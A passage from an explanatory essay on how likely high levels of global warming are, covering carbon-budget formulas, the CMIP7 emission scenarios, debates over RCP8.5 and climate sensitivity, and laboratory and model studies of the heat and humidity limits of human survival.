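Expert judgement also varies in quality, and none of the death tolls came from anything like the structured rounds of judgement behind the IPCC's burning embers. When another member of the email group pressed Spratt in March 2026 to give a number himself, he refused. "Anyone can guess a number," he wrote. "What does that show?" He thought a figure from an expert on the impacts of 4 degrees might be worth something, but doubted that anyone on the list was such an expert.

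## Emission scenarios and climate models: how likely each level is

Whether 6 degrees of warming would end civilisation matters much less if the world will never warm that much. Researchers can say a good deal about how likely each level of warming is, because warming depends mainly on how much carbon dioxide people emit and how strongly the climate responds. They know the strength of the response to within a factor of two or three. Emissions depend on what people choose to do, and nobody can give those choices a probability in the same way.

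### Two formulas

Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Each further doubling adds about as much warming as the one before, which gives the first formula:

eventual warming = climate sensitivity × log₂(C / 280)

Here C is the concentration of carbon dioxide in parts per million (ppm), and 280 ppm was the pre-industrial concentration. If the sensitivity is 3 degrees, 560 ppm eventually causes 3 degrees of warming and 1,120 ppm causes 6.

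The second formula goes straight from emissions to temperature. Warming has grown almost in a straight line with the total carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted, by about 0.45 degrees per 1,000 billion tonnes:

further warming = 0.45 degrees × (further emissions / 1,000 billion tonnes)

The table shows the results of both formulas for the four levels. The emissions are those still to come, starting from today's 1.4 degrees of warming. The last column assumes emissions continue at about 40 billion tonnes a year.

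| Warming level | ppm needed, sensitivity 3 | ppm needed, sensitivity 5 | Further emissions (billion tonnes) | Years at today's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 degrees | 444 | 369 | 1,300 | 35 |
| 4 degrees | 706 | 488 | 5,800 | 145 |
| 6 degrees | 1,120 | 643 | 10,200 | 255 |
| 8 degrees | 1,778 | 849 | 14,700 | 365 |

The air now holds roughly 425 ppm of carbon dioxide. At that concentration, the first formula gives 1.8 degrees of eventual warming with a sensitivity of 3, and 3 degrees with a sensitivity of 5. People have caused less than that so far, about 1.4 degrees, partly because the deep ocean takes centuries to warm and partly because sulphur pollution reflects sunlight. The rest is not necessarily on its way, because the formula applies only if the concentration stays constant. If people stopped emitting carbon dioxide, the ocean and land would keep absorbing it and the concentration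 would fall. In most models this roughly cancels the delayed warming, so the second formula needs no term for delay.

A similar coincidence keeps the second formula linear. Each extra tonne in the air traps a little less heat than the last, but the ocean and land absorb a smaller share of emissions as they take up more carbon, so more of each tonne stays in the air. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) uses nearly the same rule. In the summary of its October 2026 report, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), five years of emissions at the current level add around 200 billion tonnes and raise peak warming by around 0.1 degrees. That is 0.5 degrees per 1,000 billion tonnes, which agrees with the formula's 0.45 given the rounding.

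The most important omission from these sums is everything other than carbon dioxide. At 40 billion tonnes a year, the second formula gives 0.18 degrees of warming a decade, but human-caused warming has recently been 0.27 degrees a decade. Much of the difference comes from methane and other gases, and from cuts in sulphur pollution, which had been offsetting some of the warming. The formula also allows about 220 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 1.4 and 1.5 degrees. Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares* reports a UN limit of 130 billion, which is lower partly because other gases will add to the warming.

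The 0.45 figure is also uncertain. The IPCC's likely range is 0.27 to 0.63, so the emissions needed for 6 degrees could be from about 7,300 to 17,000 billion tonnes. Neither formula fully includes carbon from thawing permafrost or a large change in clouds. Both are useful for order-of-magnitude estimates and for identifying claims about 2050 or 2100 that would require more carbon than anyone could burn by then.

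### Is there enough fuel?

Van Vuuren and colleagues, who designed the new scenarios, compare emissions with the carbon in known fossil fuels. Burning all proved reserves, which companies can extract at a profit today, would release 2,866 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Adding probable reserves brings the total to 8,032 billion. Reaching 4 degrees through carbon dioxide alone would take about twice the proved reserves. Reaching 6 degrees would take more than the proved and probable reserves combined, and 8 degrees would take nearly twice the combined reserves.

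Warming of 8 degrees is still physically possible. Reserves include only fuel that is profitable to extract, so they grow when prices rise or drilling improves. Estimates of total resources, which include deposits that are undiscovered or too expensive to extract, are much larger. *The climate response to five trillion tonnes of carbon* (Tokarska et al., 2016) used climate models to estimate the warming from burning roughly all of these resources. Burning that much carbon produces about 18,300 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the models showed 6.4 to 9.5 degrees of warming by 2300. The second formula gives 8.2 degrees, so the straight line matches the models surprisingly well even at emissions far beyond anything yet observed.

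The ground probably holds enough fossil carbon to cause 8 degrees of warming. But it is hard to imagine that people would keep paying for centuries to extract it all as extraction gets more expensive and the alternatives get cheaper.

### Where current policies lead

UNEP's report projects 2.8 degrees of warming by 2100 if governments continue with current policies. If they deliver their latest climate pledges in full, the figure is 2.6 degrees, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). The lower figure depends on governments keeping pledges that their current policies don't yet meet, though news reports sometimes present it as the path the world is on.

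Climate Action Tracker, a research group that assesses national climate policies, reached a similar result a few weeks later. Its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7 degrees of warming in 2100 under current policies, with a range of 2.2 to 3.4. The previous figure was 2.6, and most of the increase came from updated historical data and better policy projections, not from new policies. If governments also meet their binding long-term targets, the projection falls to 2.1 degrees. If they meet every target they have announced, it falls to 1.9, about 0.8 degrees below the projection for current policies.

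UNEP's report uses some of the tracker's data, so the agreement between the two sources is weaker evidence than it seems. Both also depend on guesses about how policies that mostly run to 2030 or 2035 will develop over the following 65 years. Still, the estimate of 2.7°C would have to be far off for warming to reach 4°C. Total greenhouse gas emissions have grown by 0.8 percent a year over the past decade, down from 1.7 percent between 1990 and 2015, and were about the same in 2025 as in 2024. UNEP thinks it is too soon to call this a peak.

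UNEP's scenario for keeping warming below 2 degrees requires emissions to fall 24 percent by 2035, but the new pledges would cut them by 11 to 15 percent.

### The new scenarios

Van Vuuren and colleagues' seven scenarios, known as CMIP7 after the modelling project they belong to, replace the ones behind the IPCC's 2021 and 2022 reports. They start from today's policies and explore what would happen if governments strengthened, kept or abandoned them. Researchers have only begun to run them in full climate models, but in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (2026), an explainer for the website Carbon Brief, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather ran them through 841 versions of a simple climate model called FaIR. The versions differ in how strongly they respond to carbon dioxide, but all of them reproduce past warming and the heat taken up by the ocean.

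| Scenario | What happens | Carbon dioxide, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100 (90 percent range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back climate policy | 3,820 | 3.3 (2.6–4.4) |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2,814 | 2.9 (2.2–3.9) |
| High-to-Low | As High to mid-century, then net zero by 2100 | 2,566 | 2.8 (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium-to-Low | As Medium to 2040, then net zero by 2100 | 1,757 | 2.3 (1.7–3.3) |
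| Low | Warming likely stays below 2 degrees | 673 | 1.8 (1.3–2.7) |
| Low-to-Negative | Warming passes 1.5, then large-scale carbon removal | 384 | 1.7 (1.2–2.5) |
| Very Low | Warming passes 1.5 by as little as plausible | 310 | 1.6 (1.1–2.5) |

The second formula comes quite close to the model here, giving 2.7 degrees for Medium and 3.1 for High. Each is about 0.2 degrees lower than the model's result, and most of that difference is probably due to the other gases.

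On the Medium path, the world passes 2 degrees of warming around 2050 and 3 degrees around 2110. About 25 of the model's 841 versions reach 4 degrees by 2100, a chance of about 3 percent, and the chance rises to about 25 percent by 2150. On the High path, the world passes 2 degrees in the 2040s and 3 degrees in the 2080s, and the chance of exceeding 4 degrees by 2150 is about 60 percent.

These percentages describe how the climate might respond to the emissions in each scenario, not how likely those emissions are. Van Vuuren and colleagues decline to assign probabilities to the scenarios because published attempts to do so rest on judgements that many researchers don't share. They do expect High and Very Low to be less likely than the scenarios in between, since they designed both to explore the limits of what is plausible, and they warn against treating Medium as the most likely. Calculating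 an overall chance of 4 degrees therefore requires assumptions about how likely each scenario is. If Medium and High were equally likely and no other scenario were possible, the chance of passing 4 degrees by 2150 would be a little over 40 percent. The estimate would be far lower if we assumed that policies will keep getting stronger, as they have for two decades.

### The end of RCP8.5

The new set has no counterpart to the very high scenario RCP8.5, published in 2011, or to its successor, SSP5-8.5. In RCP8.5, coal use grows about fivefold by 2100 and carbon dioxide emissions triple. In SSP5-8.5, emissions reach about 126 billion tonnes a year, compared with 55 billion in the new High scenario. Van Vuuren and colleagues now call emissions that high "implausible", citing the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends.

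RCP8.5 may have been more plausible when it was published. According to *On the death of RCP8.5*, by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, global emissions had risen 30 percent over the previous decade, and clean energy was expensive. Even so, the scenario's designers placed it at about the 90th percentile of the scenarios without climate policy then available. Many scientists who later used it called it "business as usual", presenting a worst case as the expected outcome. Hausfather and colleagues blame this partly on poor communication between scenario developers and climate modellers.

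The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. recalls in *Is the New HIGH Climate Scenario Plausible?* (2026) that Jesse Ausubel, a reviewer of the IPCC's first report in 1990, complained about its "Business as Usual" scenario. The scenario assumed that the carbon released per unit of energy would stop falling, although it had been falling for more than a century. RCP8.5 had a similar flaw because it assumed a return to coal.

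The highest scenario in each of the last three rounds produced 4.6 to 4.9 degrees of warming in 2100 when Hausfather ran it through the same model. The new highest scenario produces 3.3 degrees. Only part of this drop reflects real progress. Hausfather and colleagues use the average of the older scenarios without climate policy, about 3.5 degrees, as a fairer guess at where the world was heading, and conclude that policy and technology have cut expected warming by about 0.7 degrees. The current path is 1.7 degrees below RCP8.5, so the other degree of that difference was never likely to happen. They acknowledge that nobody can know how much warming to expect had those policies and technologies not emerged. Climate Action Tracker's projections fell somewhat more, from 3.6 degrees in 2015 to 2.7 now.

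An emission scenario only describes what would follow if people burned a certain amount of fuel. It therefore can't be wrong in quite the way President Trump suggested in May 2026, when he announced that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" But for over a decade, many people mistakenly presented the scenario in question as a forecast.

The new High scenario may also be a little too high. Pielke compared it with energy statistics and found its coal use in 2100, 1.5 times the 2025 level, extreme and unlikely but plausible. He finds it implausible on its face that the carbon released per unit of energy falls at its long-term rate until 2050 and then stops falling. If the old trend continued to 2100, the same amount of energy would release about a fifth less carbon that year. This criticism is fair, but correcting the trend wouldn't reduce warming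 in 2100 by much, because most of the century's emissions would already have been emitted by then. The reasons Van Vuuren and colleagues give for a High world include shortages of materials for batteries and wind turbines, local opposition to wind farms, and trade barriers. At least the last two already exist.

### How to read older studies

Much of the impact research that used RCP8.5 or SSP5-8.5 is still sound if readers attach its findings to a warming level and not to a date. Suppose a study used SSP5-8.5 and found that a region would have forty more days of dangerous heat in the 2060s, when its models reached 3 degrees. The forty-day estimate still applies at 3 degrees, but the world would reach that level in the 2080s on the High path and in about 2110 on the Medium one. If the study gave results only for "2100 under RCP8.5", it described a world nearly 5 degrees warmer, and current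 policies have a very small chance of producing that much warming by then.

Projections of harvests and of slow changes such as sea level rise don't transfer so easily. Crops respond to both heat and carbon dioxide, and the first formula shows that 4 degrees of warming could come with about 700 ppm of carbon dioxide or with under 500, depending on climate sensitivity. A harvest projection made for one concentration may not hold for the other.

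The harm from a given level of warming also depends on the population and wealth a scenario assumes. SSP5-8.5 assumed a rich world with the means to protect itself, while the new High scenario assumes a poorer and more divided one. Van Vuuren and colleagues chose it partly because adaptation would be harder there. The middle storyline now has 9.9 billion people in 2100, a billion more than before, and income per person is 10 to 25 percent lower in most of the storylines. So an updated study could well find more harm than the original for the same warming.

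This is why climate scientists object to discarding the old results. In August 2026 the Trump administration proposed removing most references to the very high scenarios from the most recent US National Climate Assessment, published in 2023. Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist, called this a serious mistake in *The Worst Case Is Still on the Table* (Dessler, 2026). Relabelling the results by warming level would fix the problem, while deleting them would also discard sound evidence about 2 and 3 degrees of warming.

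### The dispute over 2150

In the last round the standard climate model runs stopped at 2100, though extensions of the scenarios went on to 2300. The new extensions go on to 2500, and modellers have to run all seven scenarios to at least 2150. In September 2026 Hausfather and the journalist David Wallace-Wells used the extra fifty years to argue, in a *New York Times* opinion article, that the most extreme warming is still possible. In Hausfather (2026), in *My new NYT op-ed on climate change risk*, the chances on current policies by 2150 are 77 percent for more than 3 degrees, about 30 percent for more than 4, and 6 percent for more than 5. With policies reversed, the chance of more than 4 degrees is about 70 percent and of more than 5 about 30 percent. (These are a little higher than the numbers in the Carbon Brief explainer, perhaps because the explainer counts a level as passed only when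 a 20-year average passes it.)

Pielke replied the next day in *Fool Us Once* (2026), calling the extensions a "Trojan Horse" that brings RCP8.5 back under another name. Cumulative carbon dioxide emissions in the High scenario by 2150 are about the same as in RCP8.5 by 2100, so it gets about as hot. Pielke's main objection is that nobody modelled the economy or energy system after 2100. The extensions are meant for studying ice sheets and oceans over long periods, and in Pielke's view they don't describe plausible futures and can't support a forecast.

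The scenario paper supports Pielke's point about the modelling. Van Vuuren and colleagues write that the extensions are "decoupled" from the energy and economic models, because after 2100 the uncertainties about society become too large for those models to be of much use. Emissions after that date follow curves that fit a short storyline. The opinion article attributed its odds for both 2100 and 2150 to "conventional modeling of today's policies and pathways", which is wrong for 2150. It also introduced 4 to 5 degrees as warming "this century" but then gave the 25 percent chance for 2150, a switch that a reader could easily miss. The chance by 2100 is about 3 percent.

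Pielke overstates the case in the other direction, since the paper does not call the extensions implausible. It says that the judgement of their plausibility is "limited to their geophysical dimension" and less comprehensive than for the years before 2100. Some of them only just pass this limited assessment, since emissions in the High extension may exceed all proved and probable reserves of fossil fuel. Elsewhere, though, the paper describes that extension as showing the consequences of "the highest plausible emissions levels". The team says it had no time to use energy and economic models beyond 2100 in this round but will do so in future ones. Pielke also mistakenly describes the article's odds of three in four for 3 degrees as a claim about this century, when the article gave them for 2150.

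The Medium extension isn't especially alarming either, because it assumes that people cut carbon dioxide emissions to zero during the 2100s rather than keep today's policies for another century. Pielke calculates that it adds about 1,300 billion tonnes between 2100 and 2150, while holding emissions at their 2100 level would add 1,700 billion. By the second formula, 1,300 billion tonnes would cause about 0.6 degrees of warming.

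The physical point behind the opinion article does not depend on any scenario. The world keeps warming for as long as people emit more carbon dioxide than they remove, including after 2100. If people are still emitting 34 billion tonnes a year in 2100, as in the Medium scenario, 4 degrees becomes a real possibility for the following generations. Nobody can model whether they will be, just as a person born in 1900 could not have modelled the energy system of 2026. The 25 percent is best read as the chance of reaching 4 degrees if emissions follow one particular hand-drawn curve.

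### How sensitive the climate is

For any given emissions, most of the uncertainty about warming comes from climate sensitivity and from how much carbon the land and ocean will absorb. The IPCC's 2021 report put sensitivity at about 3 degrees, likely between 2.5 and 4 and very likely between 2 and 5. Hausfather's 841 versions of FaIR match this, with a middle value of 3 and a 90 percent range of 2.0 to 5.1. Clouds are the main reason the range is so wide. The range extends further above 3 degrees than below it, so the hottest outcomes in the table are further from the middle outcome than the coolest are.

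James Hansen, who ran NASA's climate research institute for three decades, thinks 3 degrees is too low. In *Global Warming in the Pipeline* (2023), he and 17 colleagues estimated a sensitivity of 4.8 degrees, give or take 1.2. They argue that the IPCC greatly underestimates how fast and how far the world will warm. *We should listen to a renowned scientist's warning on climate change*, an essay from the Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre, ranked the paper as the most important scientific article its author had read in a decade.

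Hansen's group considers 4.8 the best estimate, which is within the IPCC's very likely range but close to its upper limit. With a sensitivity of 4.8, today's 425 ppm would eventually bring 2.9 degrees of warming, and 6 degrees would need about 670 ppm instead of 1,120. The ranges in the scenario table would all rise, but proportionally less than the sensitivity, because the ocean delays more of the warming when sensitivity is high.

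Hansen's estimate of 4.8 degrees comes mostly from the last ice age. His group put the ice age at about 7 degrees colder than the present warm period, compared that difference with the effect of the ice sheets and lower greenhouse gas levels of the time, and scaled the result to a doubling of carbon dioxide. Other researchers prefer a smaller temperature difference. Hausfather uses about 6 degrees, which alone would lower the estimate to about 4.1. The IPCC's estimate also draws on ancient climates, but combines that evidence with studies of processes such as how clouds respond to warming, and with the warming measured since the nineteenth century.

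A high climate sensitivity is harder to reconcile with the measured warming. If the climate responds so strongly, greenhouse gases should already have warmed the world by more than 1.4 degrees, unless cooling from pollution has offset much of the warming. Hansen argues that it has, and that the cleaner ship fuel required since 2020 is now reducing this cooling, which would help explain why recent warming has been so fast. But other factors could also explain the fast warming, and scientists have never measured the cooling from pollution well enough to settle the question.

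Newer evidence has done more to rule out a low climate sensitivity than to confirm a very high one. Myhre and colleagues (2025), in *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance*, compared climate models with satellite measurements of the energy entering and leaving the Earth since 2001. Models with a low sensitivity, especially one below 2.5 degrees, failed to reproduce the trend. This makes the lowest warming outcomes less likely. Hansen's estimate remains possible but is well above what most of the evidence suggests. The full climate models now running the new scenarios will calculate how much carbon dioxide stays in the air, whereas in earlier rounds this was mostly set in advance, so their ranges may well be wider than Hausfather's.

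### What 6 or 8 degrees would take

Reaching 6 degrees by 2100 looks close to impossible on present knowledge, because it would take both emissions that scenario designers no longer consider plausible and a climate that warms much more in response than the best estimate. On the High path, people emit 3,820 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2100. For those emissions to bring warming to 6 degrees, each 1,000 billion tonnes would have to cause 1.2 degrees of warming, nearly three times the best estimate and about twice the top of the IPCC's likely range. In Hausfather's runs, only 5 percent of outcomes for High exceed 4.4 degrees by 2100. Even SSP5-8.5, with twice the emissions, passes 6 degrees by then in only slightly more than 5 percent of the runs.

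Van Vuuren and colleagues' High extension shows roughly what it would take to reach 6 degrees after 2100. People go on emitting slightly more than 55 billion tonnes a year until 2180 and don't reach zero until 2250, and the temperature then settles at around 6 degrees. If emissions fall steadily over those last seventy years, the total from now on is about 10,000 billion tonnes, which matches the result of the second formula. So 6 degrees is possible in the 2200s if about six more generations burn fossil fuel faster than people do today and if there is enough fuel. A sensitivity near 5 would bring that warming sooner and make it possible with much less carbon. The Medium extension, which settles at around 4 degrees with a middling climate response, would then end up well above 4.

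Warming of eight degrees would require emitting 4,500 billion tonnes on top of that. At the High scenario's rate of 55 billion tonnes a year, this would take until nearly 2300, and people would have to find and burn far more fossil fuel than today's proved and probable reserves. A strong feedback that the formulas leave out, such as the loss of low clouds, could also bring warming to eight degrees, but in the simple model behind that idea, the clouds disappear only at very high concentrations of carbon dioxide.

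## Laboratory tests of how much heat people can survive

Heat is one of the few dangers for which researchers have calculated what 6 or 8 degrees of warming would do to people. *The existential risk space of climate change* notes that writers on existential risk often treat heat as the most direct limit to human survival. They usually put that limit at a wet-bulb temperature of 35 degrees. Physics supports a limit near that figure. Experiments on volunteers have since shown that people without cooling begin to overheat well below it, but overheating takes hours to kill a healthy adult, a delay that many popular accounts leave out.

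### How the body loses heat

A resting adult produces about 100 watts of heat and has to lose all of it to keep their core near 37 degrees. Blood can carry this heat to the skin only if the skin is cooler than the core, normally 35 degrees or less. Some of the heat then passes directly into the air if the air is cooler than the skin, but hotter air adds heat to the body, which can then cool itself only by evaporating sweat.

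Wet-bulb temperature is the lowest temperature to which evaporation can cool a surface. It is measured with a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth with air blowing over it, and sweat cools skin in much the same way as the cloth cools the thermometer. When the wet-bulb temperature equals skin temperature, evaporation removes no more heat than the air brings in, so the body retains the 100 watts of heat it produces, even with more sweat or a stronger wind.

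Sweat evaporates faster in dry air, so the same air temperature can be bearable or deadly depending on the humidity. Air at 46°C with 50 percent relative humidity has a wet-bulb temperature of about 35°C, according to Scientific American. At 10 percent humidity, the wet-bulb temperature is only about 22°C.

### Where the figure of 7 degrees comes from

Sherwood and Huber (2010), in *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress*, asked how much global warming would bring outdoor air to 35 degrees wet-bulb. They found no wet-bulb temperature above 31 degrees in weather data for 1999–2008. The yearly peak in most places was not much lower, at 26 or 27 degrees, because hot, humid air rises and sets off storms that cool the ground. They then ran a climate model at various levels of carbon dioxide. Peak wet-bulb temperatures rose by 0.75 degrees for each degree of global warming,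 because the tropics warm more slowly than the rest of the planet.

Their two best-known results come from dividing the rise in wet-bulb temperature needed to pass 35 degrees by 0.75, the rise per degree of global warming. The most humid places needed a rise of about 5 degrees, which takes roughly 7 degrees of global warming. At that point, small zones appear where a person could not shed heat during the worst hours of the year. A typical place needed a rise of 8.5 degrees, which takes 11 to 12 degrees of global warming, and the zones would then cover the places where most people now live.

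Sherwood and Huber measured warming from 1999–2008, when the world was already about 0.8 degrees above its 1850–1900 average. The first zones appear at nearly 8 degrees above that average and cover most people at 12 or more. Applying Sherwood and Huber's ratio to the usual warming levels gives these rough figures for the worst hours of the year.

| Warming level | Most humid places, wet-bulb | Typical place, wet-bulb |
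|---|---|---|
| 1999–2008 | 30–31 | 26–27 |
| 2 degrees | 31–32 | 27 |
| 4 degrees | 32–33 | 29 |
| 6 degrees | 34–35 | 30 |
| 8 degrees | 35–36 | 32 |

The 35-degree limit is generous because, as Sherwood and Huber point out, it applies to someone who is naked, resting, soaked with water, out of the sun and in gale-force wind. They thought the limit could be off by a degree or two.

They also wrote, more cautiously than many who cite them, that "one cannot be certain" places reaching 35 degrees would be uninhabitable, because people could use air conditioning. But they doubted that air conditioning would protect most people, since billions could not afford it, it would not help outdoor workers or most livestock, and any power failure could kill.

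### What weather stations have recorded

Wet-bulb temperatures of 35 degrees already occur, briefly and in very few places. Raymond, Matthews and Horton (2020), in *The emergence of heat and humidity too severe for human tolerance*, searched weather station records for 1979–2017 and found two stations with several daily peaks above 35. Most such extremes lasted only an hour or two. They occur mainly around the Persian Gulf and in South Asia, typically where wind carries moist air from a very warm, shallow sea onto hot land. The readings could be wrong by 0.5 to 1 degree, so some of the highest may not have passed 35. The upward trend is more certain, because days above 27, 29, 31 and 33 degrees all became more than twice as common.

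Sherwood and Huber missed these peaks because their data averaged conditions over large areas. Around the Persian Gulf, Raymond and colleagues found that such data were 2 to 4 degrees below the extremes recorded at stations. They estimate that after 2.3 degrees of warming (range 1.4 to 3.3), a land area as large as those averaged in such data would pass the 35-degree limit at least once in 30 years. Seven degrees of warming is therefore too high a threshold for the first dangerous events, though it may still be about right for zones that pass the limit every year.

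### Experiments in heat chambers

*Evaluating the 35°C wet-bulb temperature adaptability threshold for young, healthy subjects* (Vecellio, Wolf and colleagues, 2021) was the first study to test the 35-degree limit on people. The researchers recruited 24 volunteers aged 18 to 34 at Pennsylvania State University. Each volunteer swallowed a capsule that transmits core temperature, dressed in a T-shirt, shorts and sneakers, and pedalled an exercise bike very gently to imitate the effort of daily life. After half an hour, the researchers began raising either the humidity or the air temperature every five minutes. The volunteers' core temperature held steady at first, then began to climb without levelling off. The researchers recorded the conditions when the climb began as the limit.

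In humid air at 36 to 40°C, the volunteers' core temperature began to climb at an average wet-bulb temperature of 30 to 31°C. In drier air at 44 to 51°C, it began to climb at a wet-bulb temperature of only 25 to 28°C, because the hot air warmed them faster than their sweat could cool them. A single wet-bulb temperature therefore can't serve as the limit in every climate. For every volunteer, the climb began at a wet-bulb temperature below 35°C.

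These results don't refute the theory, because the volunteers wore clothes, moved about and had little wind to cool them. They also lived in a fairly cool part of the United States, and people who are accustomed to heat sweat more effectively. Sunshine, which the chamber lacked, would have lowered the limits further.

Later work broadly agrees. In *Validating new limits for human thermoregulation*, by Meade, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), a dozen people sat in a steel chamber in Ottawa at 42°C while the humidity rose. Grist reported that their core temperatures began to climb after several hours. The University of Ottawa's *New study validates lower limits of human heat tolerance* presents the result as confirming the lower limits. In *Validation of livability environmental limits to heat and humidity*, Xu, Rioux and colleagues (2024) used a US Army computer model and a different test, whether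 core temperature stays below about 38°C for six hours. Their limit in very humid air was 34°C at 95 percent humidity, or about 33°C wet-bulb. For a healthy young adult doing very little, the limit in humid air is probably between 30 and 33°C wet-bulb.

The warming levels in the table appear more dangerous when judged by these limits. At about 6 degrees of warming, the typical place would reach the Penn State limit in its worst hours, although the most humid places would still be just short of a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C.

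### From overheating to death

A person who passes the chamber limit has started to overheat, and death from heat stroke becomes almost certain at a core temperature of 43 degrees. *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat* (Powis, Byrne and colleagues, 2023) cites laboratory measurements of a rise of about 1 degree an hour, which would take a healthy adult from 37 to 43 degrees in six hours. In that time, most people can lie down, find shade or get into water. In *Core temperature-dependent leukocyte and neutrophil responses during prolonged heat exposure* (2026), 36 young adults completed sessions at wet-bulb temperatures of 32, 33, 34 and 35 degrees.

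Researchers can't heat volunteers until they die, so they estimate survival limits with models. In *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat* (2023), Vanos, Guzman-Echavarria and colleagues calculated how much heat a woman's body gains and loses at rest. They limited how much she could sweat, with a lower limit after 65, and looked for conditions that would raise her core temperature to 43 degrees within six hours. The table gives their results for the shade, with the wet-bulb temperature in brackets.

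| Relative humidity | Lethal air temperature, aged 18–40 | Lethal air temperature, over 65 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 53.2°C (25.8) | 46.4°C (21.9) |
| 25 percent | 49.9°C (31.3) | 45.4°C (27.8) |
| 50 percent | 43.3°C (33.6) | 42.1°C (32.6) |
| 100 percent | 34.3°C (34.3) | 34.0°C (34.0) |

The old wet-bulb limit of 35 degrees is nearly right for both younger and older people in saturated air, but it is far too high in desert air, especially for older people, who can't sweat enough to take full advantage of the dry air. Direct sun lowers the limits further.

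The model covers only heat stroke. Heat also kills through heart and kidney failure, often at much lower temperatures. The European heatwave of 2003 was deadly even though wet-bulb temperatures never passed 28 degrees. Estimating deaths therefore depends more on health records than on a survival limit.

For healthy people, the limit could be higher than Vanos and colleagues suggest. *HomoTherm*, a 2026 comparison of body-heat models, found that a model with skin fixed at 35 degrees gives a wet-bulb survival limit of 35 degrees when sweating is unrestricted, while three others give limits above 37. In the *HomoTherm* model, the skin warms as the core does, so heat can keep flowing outwards and the body may settle at a higher temperature. Researchers cannot safely test which model is right near the point of death.

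There is also little evidence on repeated exposure, because most chamber sessions last hours and heatwaves last days. Glen Kenny, who leads the Ottawa laboratory, spent three days in its chamber at 61, with a daytime temperature of 40°C. Bloomberg's *Man Shuts Himself in 104F Chamber in Quest to Study Heat Stress* (2025) reports that he felt fine on the first day. On the second, his core temperature briefly reached nearly 40°C, and by the third he had lost about 4.5 kilograms.

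### Hours of exposure at each warming level

In *Greatly enhanced risk to humans* (2023), Vecellio, Kong and colleagues used 12 climate models to count the hours a year in which outdoor air would exceed the Penn State limits.

| City | 1.5 degrees | 2 degrees | 3 degrees | 4 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Hudaydah, Yemen | 99 | 340 | 1,276 | 2,407 |
| Lahore, Pakistan | 70 | 147 | 447 | 1,014 |
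| Dubai | 32 | 118 | 384 | 784 |
| Delhi | 16 | 39 | 171 | 557 |
| Shanghai | 7 | 19 | 101 | 328 |
| Lagos | 0.4 | 1 | 12 | 109 |
| Chicago | 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 32 |

At 4 degrees of warming, Delhi would be over the limit for about 6 percent of the year's 8,760 hours. Total exposure, measured as hours over the limit multiplied by the number of people exposed, grows much faster than warming, from 86 billion person-hours a year at 2 degrees to 350 billion at 3 and 1,080 billion at 4. If eight hours count as a day, about 2.7 billion people at 4 degrees would have at least a week of such heat each year, 1.5 billion at least a month and 364 million at least three months. If the researchers had used 35 degrees as the limit, the total at 4 degrees of warming would have been under 6 billion person-hours, about 190 times smaller.

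These counts of exposure are based on the assumption that everyone responds to heat like the young adults tested in Pennsylvania. That understates the danger to the old and the ill and probably overstates it for healthy adults who are used to heat. Vecellio and colleagues mention Jacobabad in Pakistan, where wet-bulb temperatures reached 33 degrees on several days in 2022. Only 90 deaths were reported immediately after that heatwave. Early counts of heat deaths tend to be far too low, but most people exposed to 33 degrees clearly survived.

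Powis and colleagues used weather station records to find how often a place has at least six hours in a row over the Penn State limits. About 4 percent of the stations they examined had at least one such spell between 1970 and 2020. By extrapolating the trends, they estimated that the share of stations with a spell at least once a decade rises from 8 percent at 1 degree of warming to 25 percent at 2 degrees. Those shares are probably too high for the world as a whole, because the researchers kept only the 1,410 stations where extreme heat had clearly risen with global temperature.

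So far these spells have occurred in places where people know how to live with heat. Powis and colleagues think this explains why few mass deaths of healthy people have followed. They worry more about places without that experience. The body takes about two weeks to adjust to heat and loses the adjustment within a week, so people in Chicago or central Europe would be unprepared for a rare heatwave.

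A review by Tom Matthews, Radley Horton and others projects that at 2 degrees, many tropical and subtropical places would, at least once in 30 years, have heat that most people's bodies could not offset, according to Science News' *Just a small rise in global temperatures could be deadly*. At about 4 degrees, adults across some 40 percent of the world's land would face such heat, Matthews says in Cosmos' *Area too hot for humans to triple by 2°C of global warming*. For older adults, the area reaches around 60 percent at 4 to 5 degrees, and heat that can kill younger adults within hours starts to appear in the hottest subtropical regions, according to Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *Huge Areas May Face Possibly Fatal Heat Waves if Warming Continues*.

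### Outdoor work

People who work outdoors reach their limits much sooner, because muscles produce heat. Vanos and colleagues measure effort in multiples of the energy used at complete rest. Typing takes 1.8 times as much energy as rest, digging 5, building roads 6 and baling hay 7.8. In their model, a young adult in the shade at 25°C can sustain about 5 times the resting rate in humid air and over 8 in dry air without overheating. Full sun lowers both limits by about 1. In very humid air at 35.5°C, no activity beyond sitting still is safe for long.

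Workers can keep going in greater heat if they slow down and take breaks, so they usually get less done each day. Those whose pay depends on output, or whose employer sets the pace, may risk their health instead. Vanos and colleagues project fairly small average losses by the 2090s. During hours above 25°C, the safe level of effort for young adults falls by 0.25 times the resting metabolic rate in a middling emission scenario and by 0.64 times in SSP5-8.5. The difference between young adults and people over 65 is larger, at 1.3 to 2.9 times the resting rate. But these averages don't show the worst weeks, which may fall at harvest time. *Climate change and children's health* repeats an IPCC projection that, if warming passes 4 degrees, outdoor workers in parts of Central and South America would face stressful conditions on up to 250 more days a year, about as many days as a full-time employee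 works.

Working at night avoids the sun and, in deserts, much of the heat. It helps less in humid regions, where Sherwood and Huber found that the wet-bulb temperature on extreme days falls by only 2 or 3 degrees overnight. If the wet-bulb temperature peaks at 33°C in the afternoon, it is still at about the Penn State limit at night.

### Cooling and power cuts

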